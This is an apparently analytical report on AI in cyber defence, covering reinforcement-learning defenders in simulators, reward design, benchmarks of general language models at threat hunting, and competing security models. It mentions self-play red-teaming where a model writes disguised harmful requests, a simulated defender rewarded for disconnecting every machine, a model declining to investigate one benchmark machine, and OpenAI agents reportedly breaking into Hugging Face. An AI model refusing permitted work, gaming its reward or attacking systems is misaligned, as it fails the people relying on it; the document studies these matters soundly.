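Most researchers train such defenders in simulators, because the defenders learn by making mistakes and can't be allowed to make them on a network that people depend on. The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the basis of a series of public competitions called the CAGE challenges. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) describes the network in the second challenge, which has 13 machines. The defender sees four bits of information about each machine, 52 in all, and chooses among 145 actions. It can analyse a machine, remove a malicious program, restore the machine or set up a decoy to mislead the attacker. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the defender loses 0.1 points per turn for each ordinary machine the attacker controls and 1 point for each server. It also loses 10 points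 when the attacker disrupts the most important server and 1 point each time it restores a machine.

The fourth challenge is more realistic, with a team of defenders, a larger network and simulated employees whose lost work counts against the score. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, tested the two defenders that other researchers usually compare theirs with, KEEP, which also comes from Cybermonic, and H-MARL Expert. When compared directly under the standard attacker, KEEP scored about −187 and H-MARL Expert about −136, where scores closer to zero are better. But about 40 of the 51 points between them came from a one-point penalty for restoring machines, which the challenge's reward tables do not list. H-MARL Expert's lead therefore reflects how often each defender restored machines much more than how well it protected them.

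The attackers in these challenges follow scripts, and a defender can learn to beat a script without becoming good at defence. Self-play avoids this by training the attacker too. When the defender learns to stop one kind of attack, training pushes the attacker to find another, so the practice stays difficult. Computers became better than any human at Go through self-play, and Sequoia expects the same in cyber defence.

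Since 2025 researchers have applied attacker-defender self-play to language models, though mainly to protect the models themselves. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both sides, writing disguised harmful requests and learning to refuse them. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a larger effort to train an attacking model against a varied group of defending models. When the defenders learned to resist one strategy, the attacker moved on to a new one. These results show that self-play can make language models better at both attack and defence. But the defending models in these experiments are given the attack as text, whereas a SOC has to find it among millions of records.

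The closest published parallel to Sequoia's description of Corma comes from NVIDIA's work with the security company CrowdStrike. They built a copy of a computing network and fitted it with CrowdStrike's sensors. An attacking agent broke in, and a defending agent studied the resulting telemetry and wrote detection rules. The attacking agent then learned which rules had caught it and looked for another way in. The agents improved by exchanging information within this loop, while a model's parameters were trained separately, so the method is not quite self-play.

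In that training, the model's defensive task was to write search queries for logs. The developers ran each query on artificial logs alongside a correct query, and rewarded the model according to how closely the two sets of results matched. If the correct query returned ten events, and the model's query returned eight of those plus two others, the reward was 0.8. A query that still failed after five repair attempts received no reward. A computer can run this check thousands of times without human help.

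### The dispute over the reward

Sequoia thinks cyber defence as a whole has such a clear reward, based on whether an intruder got in. It likens cybersecurity to Go and chess, calling it a "zero-sum game with a clean reward", and says there is an endless supply of games to practise on. This fits badly with its other argument, that defence is an open-ended search.

Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the technology research firm Futurum, takes the opposite view in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*. He argues that AI models improve fastest when a computer can easily check their work, as it can with mathematics and code. Attackers can check whether an exploit works, but defenders have no equivalent test, because a network without a known breach may still contain an undetected intruder. He concludes that better general models will widen the gap between attack and defence about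 as often as they narrow it. He advises companies to invest more in measures they can test, such as installing fixes and blocking unnecessary connections between machines.

Both views are right, but in different settings. Montenegro's objection does not apply in a simulator, because the developers know exactly what the attacker did. If the attacker created a scheduled task and a second cloud key, a program can check whether the defender found both and how many harmless items it flagged. A developer can also repeat the exercise as often as its budget allows.

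In a customer's network, nobody has a list of the actual intrusions. When an agent raises an alarm, an analyst can investigate and record whether it was right, so the company gradually learns about false alarms but much less about missed intrusions. Suppose an agent flags 50 cases in a month and analysts confirm ten. Its recall is 100% if there were ten intrusions and 10% if there were 100, but the records would look the same. A company can get a partial answer by hiring testers to plant harmless intrusions in its live network, but this costs far more than a simulated attack and covers only methods the testers thought of.

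Even in a simulator, Sequoia's question of whether the company was breached makes a poor reward by itself. Take a company with 100 machines and a defender that earns 1 point for each day without a breach. In this invented example, it has three options:

| Action | Chance of no breach | Average reward | Average reward if each disconnected machine costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
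| Disconnect the most suspicious machine | 90% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Disconnect all 100 machines | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without a penalty for disruption, the defender learns to disconnect every machine, which stops both the intruder and the company's business. A penalty of 0.01 per machine makes the sensible option the best one, as would any penalty between about 0.001 and 0.4 here. Below that range the defender disconnects everything, and above it the defender does nothing. Someone has to set the penalty by deciding how much a day without the payroll machine matters compared with a breach, because the simulator can't determine that. A hospital and a retailer would probably decide differently.

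The charge also means that the game is no longer zero-sum, because the attacker does not gain everything the defender loses. A defender that disconnects everything loses a full point, which the attacker does not receive. Developers could make the game zero-sum again by rewarding the attacker for causing disruption, but the attacker would then practise provoking false alarms. That would prepare the defender better for saboteurs than for a thief who wants to stay unnoticed.

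Researchers have known for years that a defender may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal traffic. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023), the defender's reward is the attacker's with the sign reversed, but the defender also loses the game and receives a large penalty if too little of the network stays available. Hicks and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to prevent the same problem. The self-play researchers had to prevent a similar problem, in which a language model refuses every request, so they mixed in harmless requests that only looked suspicious.

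One set of experiments seems to support Sequoia. Bates and colleagues compared several rewards and found that a very simple one, 1 point for each step in which no machine was compromised, worked better than a complicated one with many penalties. In a simulator called Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, defenders trained with the simple reward had an average of 2.7 compromised machines, against 6.2 with the complicated one. The difference was much smaller in a version of the second CAGE challenge, 1.29 against 1.41. Defenders trained with the simple reward also restored machines less often in that challenge, although their reward didn't penalise restoring.

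However, neither simulator let the defender disconnect the network. The most drastic action was to restore one machine at a time, and restoring a clean machine used up a turn that could have gone to a compromised one. A simple reward may therefore be enough when the available actions can do little harm. Corma's agents can shut down an attacker in a real company, so they presumably have more drastic options.

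The same experiments are also evidence against rewarding a defender only according to whether disaster happened. When the only signal in Yawning Titan was a penalty for losing every machine, an average of 10.3 machines were compromised, the worst result of all. Bates and colleagues explain that as the defender improves, it loses the whole network less often and so has less to learn from. Self-play could help, because an attacker that also improves would keep causing breaches.

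### From the simulator to a real network

A network defender trains in a simulator and may learn habits that work only there. For example, simulators often make the attacker and defender take turns, but real intruders don't. When Bates and colleagues let the attacker always move first in the Yawning Titan simulator, defenders trained with the simple reward had an average of 0.9 compromised machines. When the order was random, so that the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, the average rose to 6.9.

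A change in the attacker's behaviour can do similar damage. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert against an attacker that took over machines faster and concentrated on causing harm, and both lost about six times as many points as before. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) reports that attackers that had learned through practice lowered defenders' scores more than scripted ones did. However, *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that a defender trained on a graph of the network did about as well or slightly better against new attackers, without retraining. Training against many different attackers should help, and self-play is one way to produce them.

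Most published work tests these skills only in a simulator, according to *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). The usual next step is emulation, in which real software runs on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which defenders moved from simulation to emulation succeeded as little as 66% of the time. It instead trains the defender in the emulated network from the start. This is slower and costs more per attempt, and the emulated network still has no real employees or criminals in it.

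NVIDIA's results show that detection rules can miss new attacks even when the network stays the same. On average, 42% of the rules written by the best open-model version of its system caught the recorded attack they were written for. The developers then tried 11 of the successful rules on eight new attacks of the same type, in the same environment. Only five of the 11 caught any of the new attacks, though together those five caught all eight. NVIDIA adds that the test included too little normal traffic to show how many false alarms the rules would raise in a real company.

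Corma's approach may avoid some of these problems. Many simulators give the defender a fixed list of numbers, such as the 52 bits in the second CAGE challenge, and someone has to work out how to produce that list from a real network's telemetry. A language model can read logs and write queries in the same format in a simulated company as in a real one, if both use the same security tools. Corma has not said whether the tools in its test environments are real software or imitations. Further training on a customer's data could also help the agents adapt, but that data does not come with a list of the intrusions in it.

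Rice and colleagues wrote in November that they knew of no defender in live use that had learned through reinforcement learning how to respond to attacks. If Sequoia's account is accurate, Corma's agents are already an exception. Corma has not published how often its agents find intruders in its simulated companies, so outsiders have no baseline for judging how much of that skill carries over to a customer's network.

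## Do general AI models attack better than they defend?

Corma's case for a specialised model rests largely on the claim that general models attack well and defend badly. To test this claim, Corma created simulated companies based on Fortune 500 organisations and ran hundreds of simulations with leading models, including GPT and Claude. In each simulation, a model planted a threat meant to last, and the same model then had to find and remove it. Attackers succeeded 88% of the time, and defenders detected 12% of the threats.

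Using the same model for attack and defence was sensible, because otherwise the attackers might have won simply by being stronger models. But the two percentages are harder to interpret than they look.

### What Corma's figures can mean

The percentages add up to exactly 100. That may be a coincidence, but it would always happen if Corma counted an attack as successful whenever the defender failed to find it. Both figures would then come from a single measurement, and outsiders would learn very little about how well the models attack, because even a crude backdoor would count as a success if the defender happened to search elsewhere.

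Corma may instead have counted an attack as successful once the threat was in place. The two figures would then be separate, but it would be unclear what the 12% is a share of. Attackers would have planted 264 threats in 300 simulations. Defenders would have found 32 of them if the 12% refers to planted threats, or 36 (14% of those planted) if it refers to all 300 simulations.

Sequoia Capital gives a different figure for what appears to be the same research. It says the defender failed to find a hidden backdoor 78% of the time. That means it succeeded 22% of the time, almost twice as often as in Corma's account. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The typical size of the random error in a percentage, called the standard error, is:

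**standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)**

Here p is the share of threats found and n is the number of simulations. With p at 12% and n at 300, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate is very probably within about 4 points of 12%. Even if Sequoia's 22% had its own random error, from another 300 simulations, the 10-point gap would be more than three times its standard error.

The two companies therefore probably counted different things. Sequoia writes that the defender failed "even when" it was an identical copy of the attacker, which suggests that some simulations used different models for the two roles. Sequoia also mentions only backdoors, whereas Corma's "persistent threats" could include other things. Defenders missed more than three-quarters of the threats on either figure, so the discrepancy affects trust in the numbers more than the conclusion.

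Corma also left out most of what a reader would need to judge the result:

- The number of false alarms, without which a detection rate means little.
- The time and money each side could spend. An attacker has to create one thing, while a defender may have to search the records of dozens of security tools, so equal budgets would favour the attacker.
- The harness, and whether the simulated security tools raised any alerts for the defender to start from.
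- The versions of GPT and Claude, which matter because new ones appear every few months.
- A human baseline. If experienced analysts with the same time and tools also found 12%, the test would show that the task is hard, and general models would be no worse at it than people.
- The score of Corma's own model. Corma says its agents outperform those built on other models, and this test was the obvious place to show it.

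### Hunting in raw logs

The closest published parallel is *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026), by researchers at Simbian. Simbian sells AI agents for SOCs, so like Corma it benefits if general models look inadequate by themselves. The paper tested five general models on threat hunting, using recordings of 106 real attack procedures on Windows machines. The researchers changed the times and names in the recordings and combined them into campaigns. Each hunt covered 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The model received no hints, searched the records with database queries and had to submit the exact time of every malicious event.

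The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average, and no model ever found all of them. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, sorts attackers' methods into tactics, which are broad aims such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that mark for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models did not reach it for any.

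A week later Simbian announced results for 11 models and said Opus 4.6 scored 46%, which it described as the average share of attack evidence detected per tactic. In its account of the larger test, the security conference Black Hat MEA says the model had a coverage score of 0.46 and found 4.49% of malicious events. Both figures can be true because an average per tactic counts a tactic with few events as much as one with many. Suppose a campaign leaves 1,000 malicious events, 980 from one tactic and five from each of four others. A model that finds 20 of the 980 and three of the five from each other tactic has found 32 events, or 3.2%, but its average per tactic is 48%.

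The 46% therefore reflects how many kinds of activity the model noticed, and the 4% reflects how much of the activity it listed. Even Simbian's chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, has mixed up the two figures. In MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* he called it shocking that the best model scored only 4.49%. In The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* he said the model had found "44-45 out of 100" things about an attack.

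The lower figure understates how well Opus 4.6 did. According to The Indian Express, the model could see only ten log entries at a time, and on average it saw 159 malicious events and reported 113. If 113 events are 4.49% of the total, an average campaign contained about 2,500. Black Hat MEA reports a limit of 50 queries per hunt. At ten entries per query, the model could see at most 500 entries, so even a perfect search would have found only a fifth of the malicious events, unless its queries combined several events into one entry. At least 32% of the entries that Opus 4.6 saw were malicious, compared with 1% to 5% of the logs as a whole, so it searched far better than at random.

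The 4.49% measures recall of individual events, and a real SOC would not need all 2,500 to realise that it had an intruder. Recall of intrusions was probably much higher, since 113 genuine traces should be enough to start an investigation, provided that the model did not report too many false ones with them. Still, Opus 4.6 failed to report 46 malicious events that it had already seen, and some models stopped before using all their queries because they wrongly judged the search complete, which in a real hunt would leave the intruder in place.

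Another weakness is that Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from Sigma rules, which are publicly available detection rules. Ordinary software running the same rules would have found every event in the key. A company would sensibly leave that work to such software and use a model to look for what the rules miss, but this test can't measure how well a model does that.

### Answering questions about an attack

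Models do much better when somebody tells them what to look for. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used a public competition from Splunk, whose software stores and searches telemetry. It covers two attacks on a fictional company and has 31 scored questions worth 10,300 points. An agent that answers wrongly receives a hint and loses points for it. For 23 of the questions, the researchers also gave the agent the answers to earlier ones. In July 2026 they reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had earned 93.9% of the points and GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1%.

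Some of this success came from memory. Splunk published the competition in 2017, so its answers may well be in the models' training data. The researchers checked by taking away every tool, including access to the logs:

| Model | Full test | No tools, but earlier answers | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% |
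| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% |

Opus 4.8 earned half the points without reading any logs, so its 93.9% is weak evidence that it investigates well. Claude Fable 5's result is better evidence because the model scored only 19.9% without tools and 88.4% with them. Most of its score must have come from searching the logs, although memory may have helped it recognise the answers.

The scores were also unstable. When Kassianik and colleagues repeated the test later in July with all three GPT-5.6 models, each scored 12 to 14 percentage points lower. OpenAI had verified their account between the two tests, but the researchers do not claim that this caused the drop. A difference of a few points between two models on this test therefore means little.

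Guided questions can also be hard for AI models. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses 57 tables of logs from a Microsoft cloud environment in which researchers staged attacks. They drew the evidence as a graph and had a language model generate 7,542 questions from it. For each question, the agent gets one piece of evidence as background and must find another connected to it. The best model averaged 0.606 out of 1, including partial credit for finding clues along the way.

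### Starting from an alert or a lead

SOC analysts usually have a starting point, but they aren't given a list of questions to answer. Three tests from the second half of 2026 come closer to this situation.

In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, broke into ten cloud machines and tested 23 models on them. For each machine, the models received a copy of the disk and the alerts from its security software, and had to report what the attacker had done and how to repair the machine. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions had triggered alerts, so a model could find the rest only by searching the disk for traces.

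Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 79.0% of the available points for detection and 65.7% for its repair plans. It declined to investigate one of the ten machines, and the researchers left that machine out of its average. No model found and repaired everything on any machine. The models generally dealt with what the alerts flagged and often overlooked the rest. On average they scored 75.4% for finding malicious programs, files and connections, but only 58.8% for finding the ways an attacker keeps access, such as scheduled tasks.

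Corma's defenders had to find those hidden means of access, and 58.8% is far above Corma's 12%. The models in *SecRespond* had an easier task, since they knew which machine to search and that someone had broken into it. General models may be unreliable at this work, but they did much better than a conventional scanner, which scored 2.1% on the same part of the test.

In November, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues at the security company Legion Security gave agents a single alert and let them investigate a simulated company (*LEGION*, 2026). The researchers ran 74 kinds of attack at a healthcare company with more than 600,000 recorded events, and repeated about half of the attacks at a company with over two million. They added harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as employees signing in while travelling. Agents built on GPT-5.5 found 82% to 88% of the addresses and domains that identified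 the attacker, but only 61% to 72% of those they reported were genuine. An analyst who blocked everything the agents reported would also have blocked many harmless addresses and domains.

These agents did worst when no single event stood out. Depending on their design, they found 37% to 76% of the events in attacks where a fraudster diverts a company's payments with ordinary-looking emails spread over weeks. They found 50% to 66% when an employee about to resign downloaded many files that the employee was allowed to open. This supports Corma's claim that defence requires connecting weak signals over long periods. Amouyal and colleagues are still working on a larger comparison with human analysts, so it is not yet clear whether people would do better.

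GPT-6 Astra is the newest model with a published result. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed attacks from public reports and hid them in normal activity, with attack records making up less than 0.07% of the total. An agent received three leads, only one of which came from the attack. The benchmark measured whether the agent's searches returned enough evidence to establish each of the attacker's actions. With all the logs available, GPT-6 Astra obtained that evidence for 80.3% of the actions. The required searches on the three leads yielded evidence for only 16.4% of the actions, so the agent discovered most of the attack by choosing where else to search.

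Most models did worse. The average across eleven models was 44.3%, including cases in which the researchers had removed some of the logs. The agents' final reports cited sufficient evidence for only 25.0% of the actions, because the agents often found the right records but left them out. A SOC that reads only the report would miss those parts of the attack.

The agents were also inconsistent. Without the network logs, their reports no longer supported 35.5% of the actions they had covered before, even though the remaining logs still contained enough evidence for them. Average coverage fell by only 1.6 points because newly covered actions made up for most of the loss. On this evidence, general models lack the consistency that Corma says defence requires.

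### Why the starting point matters so much

The results follow a rough pattern, with the best scores going to agents that received the most help:

| Test | What the agent starts with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Success Rate* | A specific question, often with earlier answers | 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| *LEGION* | One alert | 82% to 88% of the attacker's addresses and domains (GPT-5.5) |
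| *APTInvestBench* | Three leads, two of them false | Evidence for 80.3% of the attacker's actions (GPT-6 Astra) |
| *SecRespond* | A machine known to be compromised, with alerts | 79.0% of detection points (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| *Cyber Defense Benchmark* | Raw logs | 3.8% of malicious events (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The percentages measure different things, and the test with the lowest score used the oldest models. But improvements in newer models cannot explain most of the gap, because Claude Opus 4.6 was also tested in *SecRespond* and scored 78.2% for detection, almost as high as its successor.

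Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose a company records 10 million events in a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless events. It flags 90 malicious events and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is genuine. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one analyst about 210 working days. The general formula is:

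**genuine share of flags = (recall × m) ÷ (recall × m + false-alarm rate × h)**

Here m is the number of malicious events and h the number of harmless ones. Because h is so large, the false-alarm rate matters far more than recall. Perfect recall would raise the number of genuine flags from 90 to 100 and leave the 10,000 false ones. Fewer false alarms would help much more:

| False-alarm rate | False flags | Genuine flags | Genuine share |
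|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

Now suppose an alert about one employee narrows the search to 10,000 events, including all 100 malicious ones. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the detector from the first row flags 90 malicious events and about ten harmless ones, so about nine flags in ten are genuine. A good lead or a specific question helps a language model in the same way, by removing most of the harmless activity before the model starts.

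This would also explain why the share of genuine findings in *LEGION* fell only from 69% to 65% when the researchers tripled the number of events. The agents started from an alert and followed its traces, so they never looked at most of the added events. An agent without an alert could not ignore them so easily.

The proportions in the example are realistic. *APTInvestBench* cites a study of a real SOC in which 0.01% of network alerts came from true attacks. The example's false-alarm rates are also within the range of current models. In May, *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on public recordings of attacks. The average false-alarm rate was 0.008% on one group of recordings and 0.128% on a noisier one. At the company in the example, those rates would produce about 800 and 12,800 false flags a day.

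Those tests were easier than live monitoring. The researchers knew when each attack had happened and gave the models only the logs from that period and from equally long periods before and after it, so the models never had to search through months of logs that might contain no attack.

A model can also avoid false alarms by flagging very little. On one set of recordings, every flag GPT-4.1 raised was correct, but it scored only 0.25 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. When a detector raises no false alarms and attacks are rare, this score is roughly the square root of recall, so GPT-4.1 must have found only about 6% of what it was looking for. Corma's 12% is therefore hard to judge without the number of false alarms. A defender that finds 12% of threats with no false alarms may be more useful to a SOC than one that finds 50% and raises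 thousands.

Giving a model more data to read does not solve the problem. *BlueSTAR* (2026) compared models that read raw network events with models that read summaries from ordinary software, which first grouped the events by the person or machine behind them. A more capable model that read more raw events at a time raised more false alarms than the small GPT-4o mini. Claude Opus 4.7 would have cost $37 million a year to run on the raw events, compared with $2,000 a year on the summaries.

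Dividing the work into steps also seems to help. In *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025), models did better when they followed a fixed sequence of defined tasks than when they reasoned freely. An earlier Simbian test, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, also suggests this. Simbian's software split the investigation of an alert into clearly defined tasks, and every model completed 61% to 67% of them. A general model's poor result in open threat hunting may therefore be partly due to its harness.

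None of these tests shows how well the newest models hunt without a lead. GPT-6 Astra's result suggests they have improved at following weak leads, but the researchers still gave it three places to start. Corma has not said which models it tested, and by August they may have been a generation old.

### Comparing attack with defence

General models have become very good at attack. In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a simulated company network that it had hardened against intruders and given no deliberate way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained the target access in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took about 15 hours.

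However, that network had automatic protection on its machines but no SOC, and no person or AI model to respond to alarms. Attackers have a much easier job when they don't have to stay hidden, as those in Corma's test presumably did. A deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that a model could evade a capable security team. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

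Tests of attack and defence also set different standards. The attacker on the institute's network only had to reach one goal, by any route, while a defender in Simbian's test had to find at least half of the malicious events in every tactic. If a defender had only needed to notice an intruder, Claude Opus 4.6 might well have passed most of the time.

Kassianik and colleagues tested the same models on attack, using 39 hacking puzzles, and on defence, using the Splunk questions. GPT-5.5 scored higher in attack (94.1%) than in defence (81.0%), while Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in defence (93.9%) than in attack (76.2%). The puzzles and the questions may not be equally difficult, and the Splunk scores come partly from memory. But if general models were always much better at attack, a test with guided questions should have shown at least some sign of it.

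The researchers found a clearer difference in how much the models gained from extra spending. They let each model spend up to $2.10 per task and worked out what it would have scored with a limit of $0.80. The higher limit raised Opus 4.8's score by 18.8 percentage points in attack and 2.6 in defence. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, gained 10.3 points in attack and none in defence. They conclude that an attacker can use extra money to try again after false starts, whereas a defender often spends it on more searches after missing the important clue.

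This would be bad news for defenders if it held generally, because attackers could outspend them. The evidence is mixed, though. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points in defence but only 2.6 in attack. Opus 4.8 already had 91.3% of the defence points at the lower limit, so it could not have gained more than 8.7. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the best evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because it had plenty of room to improve. Even when they doubled its limit for the Splunk questions to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, which could easily be chance.

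The most direct comparison pits an attacker against a defender on the same network at the same time. In April, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that develops AI agents. An attacking agent first took over several simulated networks that had no defender. The researchers then added defending agents, which could make the machines' settings more secure, watch for intruders and respond to them.

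With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the attacker did far worse. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, it captured every target when unopposed but none against the most effective arrangement of defenders. On a simulated military network, it went from controlling all 16 machines to none. The defender did less well on a simulated business network, where the attacker slowed to a third of its earlier speed and gained control of 45% fewer machines. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite an earlier study of contests in which AI agents attack and defend at the same time. It found no statistically significant difference between the two sides.

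These results contradict Sequoia Capital's claim that attackers "will always have an advantage" when both sides use equally good models, but not Corma's test, in which the attacker had finished before the defender started. The defenders in April could close the ways into the network, and some had full control of every machine on it. A company that buys Corma's agents may already have an intruder, and if it runs a hospital or a factory, it may not be able to change its systems so freely. General models seem much worse at finding an intruder who is already inside and has triggered no alert than at keeping one out, and Corma's claim is most plausible for finding such intruders.

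## Is Corma's model the first of its kind, and does a specialised model beat a general one?

Corma says it is building "the first foundation model purpose-built for defensive cybersecurity". Whether it is the first depends on what counts as defence, because Cisco, Google and OpenAI had announced security models before Corma's launch on 10 August 2026. CrowdStrike announced one three weeks after the launch.

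### Earlier and rival models

| Model | Date | Built from | Trained on or for | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | April 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Text about security | Anyone |
| Sec-Gemini v1 (Google) | 2025 | Gemini | Security knowledge, with access to current threat information | Selected researchers and organisations |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber (OpenAI) | 14 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Fewer refusals; analysing compiled programs | Vetted defenders |
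| GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI) | 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Mainly fewer refusals | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Corma's model | In use from about 29 June 2026 | Not disclosed | Telemetry and practice in simulated networks, according to Sequoia Capital | Corma's customers |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | 10 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finding software flaws and exploiting them; fewer refusals | Approved security researchers |
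| Blue Solano (CrowdStrike) | 1 September 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super | Telemetry, threat intelligence and records of past intrusions | Planned for future CrowdStrike products |

Corma's claim is wrong if it means that nobody had previously built an AI model specialised for security. More than a year before Corma's first deployment, Cisco further trained an open-weight Meta model with eight billion parameters on text about security. It later added a version that follows instructions and another that reasons step by step. Cisco was not the first either, since the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) cites HackMentor, an earlier attempt to tune language models for security.

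OpenAI also made a model for defenders before Corma did. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) presents GPT-5.4-Cyber as a version of GPT-5.4 for defensive work. The model's main new capability is examining compiled software for flaws and malicious behaviour without the source code. This is useful to defenders, but Corma's definition of defence mostly excludes it.

Blue Solano is the closest rival to Corma's model. CrowdStrike (2026) trained it on telemetry from sensors on customers' machines, notes by its analysts and fifteen years of incident response records. CrowdStrike announced Blue Solano two months after Corma's first deployment, and the model does not yet seem to be on sale as a product. According to CrowdStrike, the first service to use the new family of models relies on Red Tempest, Blue Solano's attacking counterpart, to review code.

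CrowdStrike also claims to be first. NVIDIA (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying in September that the two companies had built "the first frontier models and harness purpose-built for defenders". AI Magazine's *GPT 5.4-Cyber & OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Programme* reports that in April he had thanked OpenAI's leaders for "your first frontier model purpose-built for defenders", though he may have meant only that it was OpenAI's first.

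Corma's claim to be first may be true in a narrow sense. It may have been the first company to deploy a language model trained mainly on telemetry and intended for many defensive tasks outside code. CyberGFM was also trained on telemetry, but it does one task on one network. Even the narrow claim depends on Sequoia's account of the training, because Corma has not published its own. Corma also says that it "is building" the model, so another company could finish first.

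Corma could make a second claim to being first if Globes is right that it trained its model from scratch, because every other model in the table adapts an existing one.

### Data and running costs

Sequoia Capital argues for a specialised model partly because telemetry hardly appears in the data that general models learn from. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), many SOC practitioners drew on their experience at work and also found current general models insufficient for tasks that need security expertise or knowledge of their own organisation. They asked for security-specific tools. The researchers recommend building specialised models and then comparing them with general ones, so they evidently did not consider the question settled.

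However, analysts already use general models for security work. The same study cites an analysis of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts in one SOC sent to a language model over ten months. About 93% of the queries matched recognised cybersecurity skills, but the analysts mostly wanted help understanding what they were looking at and seldom asked the model to make an important decision.

If telemetry is what general models lack, CrowdStrike is better placed than Corma to supply it. Corma had no known customers until the end of June, while CrowdStrike's customers generate trillions of security events a day, according to NVIDIA. At 200 tokens per event, one trillion events would be 200 trillion tokens, or 13 times the training data assumed in the earlier cost estimate. Most of those events are near-copies of one another, so a model would learn little from reading all of them. But CrowdStrike also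 has analysts' notes on which events turned out to be attacks, and those are much harder to obtain.

Sequoia's second argument is that a specialised model costs less to run all day. Existing models already differ widely in cost. Williams (2026) reported in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail* that Claude Opus 4.6 found three times as much evidence as Google's Gemini 3 Flash in Simbian's threat-hunting test, but cost roughly 100 times as much. A company might well accept the weaker result to save that much, or run the cheaper model on everything and the expensive one on whatever looks suspicious.

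But a low price per token does not guarantee a cheap investigation. Kassianik and colleagues added up the cost of running each model on the Splunk questions, including fees for outside databases. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 for three rounds of 31 questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose tokens are far cheaper, cost $43.50 and scored 21 percentage points lower. It used its tools 4,450 times, against 603 for Opus 4.8. A specialised model would save money only if it also learned which searches are worth making.

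Some of the saving doesn't require a new foundation model. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) describes a system that turns an analyst's plain-English question into a database query. A small model cheaply writes many candidate queries, and a large, more expensive model makes only the final choice, where judgement matters most. Either model can be replaced when a better one appears.

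### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The third argument is that a company with its own model does not need another developer's permission to use it. In July, Hugging Face learned how much this can matter while it was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Hugging Face's security team wanted AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. The team first tried leading commercial models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

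The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. Its agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Another benefit, it says, was that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in the log left the company. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

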